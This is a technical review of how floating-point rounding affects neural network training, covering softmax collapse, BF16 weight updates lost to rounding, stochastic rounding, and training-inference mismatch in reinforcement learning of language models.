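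Networks that keep training long after memorising their data can also show sudden spikes in the loss. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) describes a repeating cycle in which the last layer's weights grow rapidly, the loss spikes and the weights then level off, and attributes these "slingshots" to adaptive optimisers such as Adam. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that calculating the loss in lower precision could trigger them in a one-layer transformer.

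Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, trace the spikes to the missing gradient. The final layer has a vector of weights for each of the K classes, and it multiplies this vector by the features h, the outputs of the layer before, to get the logit. The gradient for a class's weights is the gradient for its logit times h. Since the logit gradients should sum to zero, the average W̄ of the K weight vectors should never move. After collapse, however, the logit gradients add up to p, the total probability of the wrong answers. Liu and colleagues show that in one step of plain gradient descent, on average,

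- W̄ changes by −(ηp/K)h̄, and
- the average feature vector h̄ changes by −ηpW̄.

The rounding error therefore pushes W̄ away from h̄. Once W̄ points in the opposite direction, h̄ grows longer, which pushes W̄ further. Both eventually grow by a factor of 1 + ηp/√K per step. Liu and colleagues call this growth numerical feature inflation. The loss doesn't oppose the movement of W̄, because it shifts all logits equally and so leaves the probabilities unchanged.

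With plain gradient descent at a normal learning rate, this would be far too slow to matter. In FP32, p is at most about 6 × 10^-8 after collapse, so with ten classes and a learning rate of 0.001, doubling would take at least 37 billion steps. But Adam divides the gradient by √v plus a small constant ε, usually 10^-8. When gradients are tiny, this can raise the effective learning rate to as much as 0.001/10^-8 = 100,000, at which doubling takes about 370 steps. Liu and colleagues tested this by switching from Adam to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 once the loss reached zero. The loss spiked at about the same epoch as with Adam.

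As the features grow, the margins of some training examples fall below the threshold and their correct-answer gradients suddenly return. By then, Adam's √v has adapted to much smaller gradients, so the next step is very large. In one run, typical updates in the last layer jumped from about 10^-5 to 4 × 10^-4, and the loss rose to the level of random guessing. Adam's formula gives an update of 4 × 10^-4 if the gradient jumps from 3 × 10^-9 to 1.2 × 10^-7. But the formula doesn't explain why the earlier updates were so small, since a steady gradient of 3 × 10^-9 would produce updates of about 2 × 10^-4.

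The experiments support the main claim more directly. Calculating only the loss in FP64 removed the spikes, even with FP32 weights. So did subtracting the average logit gradient from each logit gradient, which makes the gradients sum to zero again. In FP32, spikes appeared in all 20 image-classification runs across four architectures. A fifth architecture, ResNet-18, had none. Liu and colleagues attribute this to p falling too quickly for the feedback to build up.

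### The same loss without the rounding error

Barron and colleagues calculate the correct answer's gradient as −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)) instead of 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1. The two expressions are equal in exact arithmetic, but the first keeps e^(−m) in the numerator, so it isn't lost if the denominator rounds to 1. This isolates the effect of rounding better than StableMax does, because it leaves the mathematical loss unchanged.

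The corrected loss removed the slingshots. Whether this improved accuracy on new examples depended on what controlled the size of the weights. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, with neither weight decay nor layer normalisation, training reached 61% accuracy with both the ordinary and corrected losses. At around step 1,250, the margin hit the FP32 threshold and a spike cut accuracy with the ordinary loss to 23%, while accuracy with the corrected loss continued to 85%.

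The harm was smaller with weight decay. The table gives Barron and colleagues' results for addition modulo 31, using a one-layer transformer and Adam's usual ε of 10^-8. Each format is the one used for the logits in the loss calculation. The accuracies are averages over three to five seeds, with standard deviations.

| Format | Accuracy, ordinary loss | Accuracy, corrected loss | Final margin, ordinary | Final margin, corrected |
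|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 93.3 ± 7.4% | 100.0 ± 0.1% | 5.1 | 17.9 |
| FP32 | 94.3 ± 5.4% | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| FP64 | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 17.9 | 17.9 |

The corrected margin stops near 18 because Adam's steps shrink once the gradient, which is roughly e^(−m) at margin m, falls below ε. Weight decay then balances these smaller steps at a margin of about log(1/ε), or 18.4 for ε = 10^-8. This is just above the FP32 threshold of 16.6, so the ordinary loss collapses before reaching it. With ε = 10^-7, the balance would be at 16.1, below the threshold, and the ordinary loss settles without spikes.

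Making the gradients sum to zero is not enough. Liu and colleagues' subtraction gives the correct logit only 1/K of the gradient it should have. On the same task, the subtraction reached 97.9% with an ε of 10^-8 but only about 49% with smaller values of ε.

Slingshots can also help. Barron and colleagues explain this for networks that have layer normalisation before the output and no weight decay, where larger weights don't change the logits but make each update smaller relative to the weights. A spike that inflates the weights therefore acts like a cut in the learning rate. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues describe their main runs on modular division as having neither layer normalisation nor weight decay, yet they saw accuracy on new examples rise with each spike on this task, eventually to 100%.

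*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) also reports one comparison that goes against the usual pattern. With the weights held at a fixed, very large size, the network generalised after about 25,000 steps in FP32, where the collapse rate was 31%, but still hadn't generalised after 60,000 steps in FP64. At a slightly smaller weight size, there was no collapse in either format, and the two took about equally long to generalise. Softmax Collapse can therefore shift the outcome in either direction, depending on the training setup.

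Changing the order of additions seems to make runs diverge randomly, whereas collapse removes the same part of the gradient every time. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) compares runs on one and four processor threads for 300 seeds. One seed fell from 80% accuracy to 0% and another rose from 25% to 100%, but the number of seeds that generalised did not detectably change.

Rounding can also make a gradient nonzero when it should be zero. In distillation, a student network learns to match a teacher's probabilities. If both have the same weights, the gradient should be zero, but standard software calculates the two sets of probabilities in slightly different ways. Barron and colleagues started a student with its teacher's weights and found a leftover gradient of about 10^-3 in BF16. Adam amplified it, and the student drifted away from the teacher and became less accurate. With a corrected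 distillation loss, its accuracy stayed at 100%.

(Maaz found that the first published version of the corrected softmax could return invalid gradients when all logits but one were minus infinity, as happens in attention. Barron and colleagues have since fixed the code and say that the version behind their results didn't have this bug.)

### The slope of ReLU at zero

Exact zeros also matter in ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative inputs with zero. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. At exactly zero, the slope is undefined, and standard software uses 0. In exact arithmetic, if the initial weights and the step size are random, the probability that this choice ever affects training is zero.

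Computers round sums to a finite set of values, so positive and negative terms can cancel to exactly zero. In *Numerical influence of ReLU′(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021) trained two networks on handwritten digits in FP32, with the same initial weights and batches. One network set the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, and the other set it to 1. Their weights were identical until step 65, when a ReLU received an input of exactly zero and the weights began to diverge. In FP64, the weights stayed identical.

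Bertoin and colleagues then drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units. For each set, they calculated the gradients on the whole dataset once with each slope.

| | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of weights for which at least one batch was affected | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Share of batches affected | 0.05% | 0.0002% | 0% |
| Median difference, relative to the gradient with slope 0 | 117 times | 25 times | none |

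Few batches were affected, but their gradients differed hugely. When Bertoin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, changing the slope at zero from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy from about 75% to 63% in one run and 55% in another. For VGG11, a smaller image classifier, using FP64 removed the harm from a slope of 1, but in 16 bits they couldn't train the network with that slope. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over the batch, also removed the effect in VGG11, and Adam reduced it.

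With the standard slope of 0, precision hardly affected VGG11's accuracy. Rounding therefore makes the choice of slope matter, but the standard choice avoids the loss of accuracy.

### How often language models reach these margins

Most of the evidence on collapse comes from small networks trained to near-zero loss. In FP32, an example collapses only when its loss falls below about 6 × 10^-8. A language model with a perplexity of 10, similar to the larger models that Ozkara and colleagues trained, has an average loss of 2.3 per token. Barron and colleagues say that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training, and they didn't test their correction on a language model.

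When Prieto and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small with StableMax instead of softmax, the correct token was among the model's top five guesses 51.9% of the time, down from 60.5%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 65.9%. A loss function that prevents collapse can therefore do worse than softmax when collapse is not the main problem.

In language models, the loss on some tokens does round to exactly zero. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 110 million weights on 13 billion tokens of web text, without weight decay. About 4,000 of the 131,072 tokens in each batch had zero loss. Many came from predictable phrases, such as "example.org". The rest of the batch still produced ordinary gradients, which would keep Adam's √v from shrinking as it does before a slingshot.

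The direct effect of these missing gradients is tiny. Each is below 6 × 10^-8, so all 4,000 add up to less than 0.0003, while a single token with a predicted probability of one half has a gradient of 0.5. Their effect could still accumulate over many steps, because the loss doesn't oppose movement of W̄. But the model's average logit grew more at higher precision, reaching 498 with the loss in FP64 and 183 with the loss in FP32. Liu and colleagues suggest that common tokens already push the logits upwards and that the rounding error partly counteracts this. They give only one result for each precision, so the gap could also be random divergence.

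The risk depends more on the precision of the loss calculation than on the precision of the matrix multiplications. Liu and colleagues' language model used BF16 for most calculations but FP32 for the loss. If the loss had also been in BF16, it would have rounded to exactly zero for every token with a probability above about 99.6%.

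## Weight updates too small to be stored

A correct, nonzero update can still have no effect, because adding it to the weight can give a result that rounds back to the weight's old value. This is why the BF16 weight in the earlier example stayed at 1 despite updates of 0.001. The problem is most serious in fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a narrower task, usually with very small updates.

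### The half-spacing rule

Under round-to-nearest, a stored weight changes only if the update is larger than half the spacing to the next representable number. In BF16 the spacing is between 1/256 and 1/128 of the weight. Every update smaller than 1/512 of the weight therefore vanishes, as do some updates of up to 1/256.

Near 0.02, for example, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 2^-13, or about 0.000122, apart. Suppose every update is +10^-6. The result depends on how the computer stores the weight:

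- Without master weights, round-to-nearest returns the old value at every step, so the weight never moves.
- With FP32 master weights, the updates add up. A master weight that starts at a BF16 number is at the centre of the interval that rounds to that number. After about 61 updates it reaches the edge, and the BF16 copy jumps by 0.000122.
- With stochastic rounding and no master weights, each update has a 0.8% chance of moving the weight by 0.000122, so the weight moves about once in 122 steps.

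With master weights, each time the copy changes, it jumps ahead of the master. If the master increases steadily for a long time, the copy is ahead as often as it is behind. But fine-tuning usually starts from a model stored in BF16, so every master weight starts at the centre of its rounding interval, and all the copies lag at first.

Updates to large weights are also more likely to be lost to rounding. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so large and small weights receive updates of similar size, but the gaps between representable numbers are wider around large weights.

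| Weight | BF16 spacing | Updates of 10^-6 before the BF16 copy changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.0000019 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | about 61 |
| 0.2 | 0.00098 | about 488 |

Without master weights, updates of this size can't change any weight with a magnitude above about 0.0005, so only the smallest weights keep changing. If the learning rate falls during training, some of those stop changing too.

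This error is biased from the start. *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a weight is stuck, its rounding error exactly cancels everything the optimiser has added to it.

### A ratchet at powers of two

The spacing between representable numbers doubles at every power of two, so a weight at a power of two can move towards zero with a smaller update than it needs to move away. In a calculated example, a BF16 weight of 1.0 without master weights receives an update of either +0.003 or −0.003. The next number up is 0.0078 away, so 1.003 rounds back to 1.0, but the next number down is only 0.0039 away, so 0.997 rounds to 0.9961.

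Just below 1.0, the spacing is 0.0039 in both directions, and either update moves the weight by one full spacing. The weight can therefore return to 1.0 but not rise above it. If the two updates are equally likely, the average weight would stay at 1.0 in exact arithmetic, but in BF16 it falls to about 0.90 after 1,000 updates.

This drift requires updates between about 0.2% and 0.4% of the weight, since smaller ones change nothing and larger ones can cross the barrier. FP32 master weights prevent it because they can store values such as 1.003. Stochastic rounding also prevents it because its errors average to zero in both directions. The fine-tuning studies below count how many weights change but don't compare upward and downward moves at powers of two, so they don't measure this drift.

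### How gradient descent stalls

*On the influence of stochastic roundoff errors and their bias* (Xia, Massei and colleagues, 2022) analyses how round-to-nearest can stop gradient descent before it reaches the minimum. In one example, gradient descent is used to minimise (x − 1024)² in the 8-bit format E5M2, and x stops short of 1024 even though the format can represent that value exactly.

The representable numbers below 1024 include 896, 768 and 640, which are 128 apart. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update at 640 is 76.8, which is more than half the spacing, so x rounds up to 768. The update there is 51.2, which is less than half the spacing, so x stays at 768 forever.

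More generally, near a minimum θ with curvature a, the update is ηa|w − θ|. With spacing s, the weight stalls when

|w − θ| < s/(2ηa).

Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the distance at which a weight can get stuck. The weight also stops on the side it came from, which shifts the average result towards the starting point. (In real training, gradients vary between batches, so an unusually large update can still get a stalled weight moving.)

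Stochastic rounding prevents permanent stalling, but progress can be slow. At each step, x moves from 768 to 896 with probability 0.4, or from 896 to 1024 with probability 0.2, so it takes 7.5 steps on average to get from 768 to 1024.

Xia and colleagues speed this up by making the rounding biased on purpose. Their signed rounding stores the upper neighbour with probability

p = (x − x₋)/(x₊ − x₋) − ε·sign(g),

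limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here g is the gradient, and ε sets the strength of the bias. A negative gradient means the weight should increase, so the rule rounds up more often. Unless p reaches one of its limits, the average error is ε times the spacing, in the direction that lowers the loss. With ε = 0.25, the two probabilities in the example rise to 0.65 and 0.45, and x reaches 1024 in 3.8 steps on average.

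They also derive a general bound for convex losses. In exact arithmetic, the loss after k steps is above its minimum by at most

2L‖x₀ − x*‖²/(4 + Lηk),

where x₀ is the starting point, x* the minimum and L a limit on how fast the gradient can change. With rounding, apart from changes to the constants, a sum of terms 1 − αⱼ over the k steps replaces k. The number αⱼ is proportional to how much the rounding of the new weight raises the loss at step j. If the rounding lowers the loss, αⱼ is negative and the bound falls faster.

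The disadvantage is that the bias doesn't shrink with the gradient. Suppose the minimum is at 1000, which E5M2 can't represent. With either kind of stochastic rounding, x eventually jumps between 896 and 1024. Its average position is exactly 1000 with unbiased rounding, but about 971 with signed rounding at ε = 0.25. Xia and colleagues also warn that a large ε can cause oscillations. In their tests on logistic regression and a small neural network, signed rounding generally converged faster than both round-to-nearest and unbiased stochastic rounding.

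### Permanent loss in robot fine-tuning

Developers of robot models often fine-tune without master weights to save memory. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, examined 12 open codebases for models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In nine, a default or documented recipe stored the trainable weights in BF16 with no FP32 master copy. Five of the nine train only small added matrices, at learning rates high enough for BF16 to store the updates.

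Singh fine-tuned SmolVLA, a model with 450 million weights, and compared its stored weights before and after every 100th step. With all trainable weights in BF16, 79 to 99% of the updates left the stored weight unchanged at the default learning rate of 10^-4, and 96 to 99.95% did at a tenth of that rate. An update as large as the default learning rate would leave only 12% of the weights unchanged, but most updates are much smaller than that.

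The table shows how often the trained models succeeded at ten simulated object-handling tasks. The BF16 column is for models trained with the recipe from LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot-learning library. This recipe keeps most trainable weights in BF16. Singh used three seeds per setting for SmolVLA and two for π0.5, a model with about 4 billion weights.

| Model | Learning rate | Mostly BF16 weights | FP32 weights |
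|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10^-4 (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA, new plan every 10 actions | 10^-4 (default) | 88.4% | 92.6% |
| SmolVLA | 10^-5 | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.5 × 10^-5 (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5 | 2.5 × 10^-6 | 5.1% | 80.9% |

In each row, every run with FP32 weights beat every run without them. The gaps were much larger at low learning rates, which fits the stalling formula. But the models trained at those rates were undertrained even in FP32, so the harm in ordinary use is probably smaller than these gaps suggest.

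The training loss was a poor indicator of whether a model would succeed. For π0.5 at the lower learning rate, the loss fell to 0.25 with mostly BF16 weights and 0.19 with FP32 weights, but the mostly BF16 model nearly always failed, while the FP32 model usually succeeded.

These comparisons don't show that BF16 storage makes good results impossible. Losing updates acts partly like a lower learning rate, and Singh didn't test whether a higher rate would compensate. In an experiment Singh cites, a small language model had a lower loss with BF16 weights than with FP32 weights at the highest learning rate, but a higher loss at two lower rates. The BF16 runs also stored the optimiser's running averages in BF16, though in Singh's simulation this changed the average step by less than 0.2%.

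Other people's published models show the same loss of small updates. Of 291 SmolVLA fine-tunes that Singh sampled, 289 used BF16 to store the part of the network that produces movements. In 40 of these with known training settings, a median of 22% of the weights checked were bit-for-bit identical to those in the starting model.

### Delay in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One piece of software, the rollout engine, generates the answers, and another, the training engine, computes the gradients. The optimiser usually keeps FP32 master weights, but both engines calculate with a BF16 copy.

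Most of this copy stays the same from one step to the next. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights at a learning rate of 3 × 10^-6. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but only about 1% of the BF16 values changed. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that 1 to 3% of the values changed per step across several model families, and about 1% with each of three training algorithms.

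The master weights keep the missing updates, so the copy can catch up later. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026), the rollout engine's model lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the optimiser. Most runs lasted only 150 steps, so the delay could affect much of the training.

In one of their experiments, the model had to work out who was lying in 64 logic puzzles. One optimiser step at a learning rate of 10^-6 changed each weight by only about a millionth, but it raised accuracy from 17% to 84% when the rollout engine used FP32 weights. With round-to-nearest BF16 weights, accuracy was still 19% after three steps.

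Gao and Gao then replaced round-to-nearest with unbiased rounding and used the same rounded copy in both engines. The table gives final accuracy on new problems in percent, with standard deviations where they had several runs.

| Task | Round-to-nearest | Unbiased rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 33 ± 10 | 57 ± 16 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.3 ± 2.5 | 76.4 ± 2.4 |
| MATH, levels 3–5, 0.6B model | 50.6 ± 2.5 | 53.3 ± 1.5 |
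| MBPP+ (programming) | 59.5 ± 0.7 | 61.8 ± 1.7 |
| Nim (a game) | 57.0 | 58.0 |
| List functions | 66.8 | 52.3 |

In Nim, unbiased rounding led round-to-nearest by 10 to 30 points for the first 100 steps, but the two methods ended close together, as one would expect if round-to-nearest only delayed learning. On zebra puzzles, all three round-to-nearest runs improved at first and then collapsed. One of the four runs with unbiased rounding also fell sharply near the end.

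On list functions, the delay seems to have helped. With round-to-nearest, the model kept writing long derivations and scored higher than with unbiased rounding, where by step 29 it had stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only answers. When Gao and Gao instead gave the engines an unbiasedly rounded running average of the master weights, accuracy rose to about 71%. This suggests that the delay had smoothed out changes that would otherwise have pushed the model early on into answering without written reasoning.

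Unbiased rounding finished an average of 6.1 points ahead across 25 matched pairs of runs. It was more than one point ahead in 18 pairs and more than one point behind in one. The direction is consistent, but the models had at most 4 billion weights, and several tasks had only one run per method.

The master weights can end up worse than the BF16 copy. In one programming run with round-to-nearest, the copy scored 59.8% and the FP32 master 9.1%. The engines had never used the master's extra digits, so training could not correct their effect. Anyone who saved that model in a finer format than BF16 would have got a much worse model. With unbiased rounding, the master and the copy stayed within 3 points.

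### BF16, FP16 and stochastic rounding compared

Nazemi and colleagues tested more directly whether low precision slows learning. They trained models with 1.5, 14 and 30 billion weights on mathematics problems at a learning rate of 10^-6. FP16 has three more fraction bits than BF16, so the smallest update that changes a weight is one-eighth as large. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, 9.21% of the FP16 weights had changed after four optimiser steps, compared with 1.16% of the BF16 weights.

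FP16 also reached a given reward in fewer steps. This wasn't due to disagreement between the engines, because the gap remained when both engines produced exactly the same probabilities. Two other changes had the same effect as switching to FP16:

- In simulated formats with BF16's range but more fraction bits, each extra bit sped up learning. With ten fraction bits, as in FP16, the reward followed the FP16 curve closely.
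- Stochastic rounding of the master weights to BF16 matched FP16's reward curve for every model and dataset they tried.

The second result is particularly informative because stochastic rounding keeps BF16's coarse spacing and adds noise. Its main advantage is that it doesn't systematically suppress updates.

Doubling the learning rate also let BF16 match FP16's speed, but at rewards above 0.7, the model then moved about 1.5 times as far from the original. This distance is the KL divergence, which measures how much two models' predicted probabilities differ. With stochastic rounding, the model stayed about as close to the original as with FP16. Nazemi and colleagues cite work in which this distance predicts how much a model forgets.

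Plain BF16 started behind on competition problems but usually caught up, so the effect was mostly a delay. The 30-billion-weight model may be an exception, since its answers ended up about 25% shorter with stochastic rounding than with either of the other methods. Nazemi and colleagues don't explain this or report the variation between seeds.

FP16's narrow range is a practical disadvantage. In early tests on a model with 397 billion weights, numbers often became too large for FP16, and the software had to skip the steps where this happened.

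### Does reinforcement learning really change few weights?

The half-spacing rule is also relevant to a dispute about how reinforcement learning changes a model. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes only 5 to 30% of the weights. This could mean that learning is confined to a small part of the network, or that many small changes are rounded away in BF16.

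Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, first corrected the way of counting. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated weights as unchanged if they differed by less than a fixed amount, 10^-5. By that rule, a weight that doubles from 10^-6 to 2 × 10^-6 hasn't changed. Zhu and colleagues instead count a weight as unchanged if

|w′ − w| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w|, |w′|),

where w and w′ are the values before and after training. Different BF16 numbers always differ by at least about 0.4%, so only identical ones pass this test.

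With this measure, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged in the models examined. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 0.6 to 19% unchanged. In one 14-billion-weight model trained both ways, reinforcement learning left 68% unchanged and supervised fine-tuning left 19%. These percentages are lower than the 99% per step because small updates accumulate in the master weights and eventually change the copy. The lowest reinforcement-learning figures came from training that lasted more than 3,000 steps.

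The corrected measure shows reliably whether the stored BF16 value changed, but not whether the FP32 master did. Several results suggest that the masters of most "unchanged" weights had moved. Nearly all gradients are nonzero, and when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Zhu's group and Miahi and Belilovsky both cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which most of the sparsity disappeared with FP32 weights. The large number of exactly unchanged weights is therefore mainly a BF16 artefact.

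Zhu and colleagues accept that BF16 makes the sparsity visible, but argue that reinforcement learning also tends to change certain weights. They compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. For pairs of runs, they divided the number of weights in one middle layer that changed in both runs by the number that changed in at least one. This overlap was 0.55 to 0.60, whereas it would have been 0.37 to 0.47 if each run had changed weights at random.

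Part of this overlap must come from rounding, because small weights cross the threshold more easily in every run. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights changed more often than expected by chance, but their random baseline doesn't account for weight size. They also rotated or rearranged some weight matrices without changing the model's output, and the overlap in those layers fell to chance level. They interpret this as evidence that the trained network's structure determines which weights change. But these operations also change which positions hold small weights, so the half-spacing rule would predict a similar drop.

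Their evidence on singular values depends less on rounding. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the largest singular values of the weight matrices or the corresponding directions, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. This suggests a real difference in how the two methods change a model, although the lower learning rates typical of reinforcement learning could account for some of it. One could test whether reinforcement learning changes particular weights more than others by comparing how far FP32 master weights of similar size moved.

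## Reinforcement learning when two engines round differently

Even when the BF16 weights receive every update, reinforcement learning has another source of bias. The rollout engine generates the answers, and the training engine computes the gradients. The two engines round differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. In effect, the training engine computes gradients from answers generated by a slightly different model.

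### Why the engines disagree

Developers optimise rollout engines such as vLLM for speed. These engines produce an answer one token at a time, while the training engine processes the finished answer all at once. The two engines add numbers in different orders and round intermediate results at different points.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compares the two engines on one sentence from Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Most tokens had almost the same probability in both engines, but at one point the rollout engine's most probable next token was "that", while the training engine's was a colon followed by a line break. In a training run with a smaller model, the average gap in log-probability was small, but the largest gaps were close to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

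The disagreement is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts process a token. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the gaps between the two engines' logits. In an ordinary model, the gaps stayed close to zero, as expected from BF16 rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also small, but a few were very large, and the large ones grew when the engines chose different experts in more layers.

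### How sampling turns the disagreement into a bias

Let p(y) be the training engine's probability for an answer y, and q(y) the rollout engine's. The advantage A(y) is the answer's reward minus the average reward for answers to the same problem. Training should raise the average reward of answers from p. Since the gradient of p(y) is p(y)∇log p(y), the correct update direction is

Σ p(y) A(y) ∇log p(y), summed over all possible answers.

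But the answers come from q, so the average update is Σ q(y) A(y) ∇log p(y). The difference is

bias = Σ [q(y) − p(y)] A(y) ∇log p(y).

Sampling more answers doesn't reduce this bias, because it is an error in the average.

For example, suppose the model has to choose between two next words that are equally good and both have an advantage of +0.5. The training engine gives each a probability of 0.50, but the rollout engine gives the first 0.51. The correct gradient for the gap between the two logits is zero. The average update is

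0.5 × (0.51 × 0.5 − 0.49 × 0.5) = 0.005,

which makes the first word more probable just because the rollout engine picks it more often. With an advantage of −0.5, the update would make it less probable.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of this effect, which they call drift, following Marek and Ryabinin. At each point in an answer,

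drift = −ā ∇KL(q‖p), with KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log[q(v)/p(v)].

Here ā is the average advantage at that point, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens v. Advantages average to zero over all answers to a problem, but they tend to be positive after a good step and negative after a mistake. The drift therefore moves p towards q at some points and away from q at others.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is also the average amount by which a sampled token's log-probability is lower in the training engine than in the rollout engine. It is never negative, so even logit errors that average to zero can produce a one-sided gap in the log-probabilities of sampled tokens. Suppose two words have equal logits in the training engine, and rounding in the rollout engine changes the first logit by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. With +0.1, the rollout engine picks the first word 52.5% of the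 time, and the sampled word's log-probability is on average 0.00125 lower in the training engine. With −0.1, it picks the second word 52.5% of the time, and the average gap is the same, because in both cases the rollout engine more often picks the word whose probability the rounding error raised.

### Small gaps add up over long answers

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the gaps in log-probability between the two engines add up over the answer. If the gaps are independent and typically 0.01 per token, their sum over 10,000 tokens has a spread of √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. One engine's probability for a whole answer can easily be 2.7 times the other's. The gaps also have an average in one direction of about half the variance, or 0.00005 per token, which adds up to 0.5 over the answer.

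Real gaps can be larger. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) measured a divergence of 0.00065 per token for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, in BF16. The answers averaged about 5,600 tokens, so their log-probability was on average about 3.7 lower in the training engine, which corresponds to a probability about 40 times lower.

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that for answers of length T and rewards of 0 or 1, the bias in the gradient is at most 2BΔT². Δ bounds the difference between the engines' next-token probabilities, and B bounds the size of the gradient of a token's log-probability. One factor of T comes from summing over the tokens. The other arises because the text each engine would have produced before a given token differs more as that text gets longer. This bound is a worst case, and the bias would grow more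 slowly if the errors partly cancelled.

### Importance weights and the bias from truncating them

The standard correction multiplies each answer's update by its importance weight, w(y) = p(y)/q(y). The rollout engine's probability then cancels:

Σ q(y) w(y) A(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ p(y) A(y) ∇log p(y).

This weighting removes the bias but can add a lot of noise. If log w is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average squared weight is 2.7. With a standard deviation of 3, it is about 8,100, so a few answers dominate the update.

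Training programs therefore usually truncate the weights, replacing w with min(w, C) for some cap C, which brings back some of the bias. If p(y) is 0.03 and q(y) is 0.01, the weight should be 3, but a cap of 2 makes the answer count as if p(y) were 0.02. In the example with a spread of 1, a cap of 2 lowers the average weight from 1 to 0.81. The missing 0.19 comes entirely from answers that are more than twice as probable in the training engine as in the rollout engine.

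Many programs compute a separate weight for each token, which is less noisy. But Yu and colleagues point out that token weights correct only for the choice of the next token, not for the probability of the text before it.

They also found that a fixed cap affects mainly tokens of which the model is unsure. Let ε be the difference between the two engines' log-odds for a token. The token's weight is then

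w = p + (1 − p)e^ε.

If e^ε is 3, the weight is 2.8 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. A cap of 2 therefore truncates only the first weight, although ε is the same for both tokens. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap of 1 + 2.3(1 − p), which falls as p rises.

They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics and tested them on five benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over three seeds.

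| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact token weights | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Token weights with a fixed cap | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| Token weights with the variable cap | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |
| FP16 instead of BF16 | 31.02 | 36.07 | 68.53 |

The variable cap did best on all three models, though most of the differences were small. A badly chosen cap was far worse than no correction. On the first model, a fixed cap of 1.13 truncated about as many tokens as the variable cap, but accuracy fell to 8.88%, well below the 28.93% before training. Results varied widely between seeds, but this suggests that the bias from truncation can be worse than the mismatch it is meant to correct.

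### FP16 instead of BF16

Another approach is to make the engines agree more closely. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) switched both engines from BF16 to the more precise FP16, which made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

They tested the effect on 1,460 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B could solve between 20% and 80% of the time before training, so a good training method should get close to 100%. In BF16, the common algorithm GRPO peaked at 73% in one training program and 84% in another, then collapsed. Adding truncated importance weights for each token raised these peaks to 82% and 88%, but the runs still collapsed. Weighting whole answers and discarding those with large weights kept training stable, but learning was slow and accuracy never passed 95%. In FP16, a simple policy gradient with importance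 weights reached about 99%.

The pattern held for other models and methods. BF16 training of the 3-billion-weight OctoThinker became unstable after about 150 steps. A BF16 run that trained only small matrices added to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after about 600 steps. The matching FP16 runs stayed stable.

FP16 probably helped both by reducing mismatch and by losing fewer small weight updates than BF16. Losing fewer updates sped up learning in Nazemi and colleagues' experiments. FP16 barely helped the mixture-of-experts models in the table above, but Yu and colleagues' uncorrected runs didn't collapse, so there was less for it to fix.

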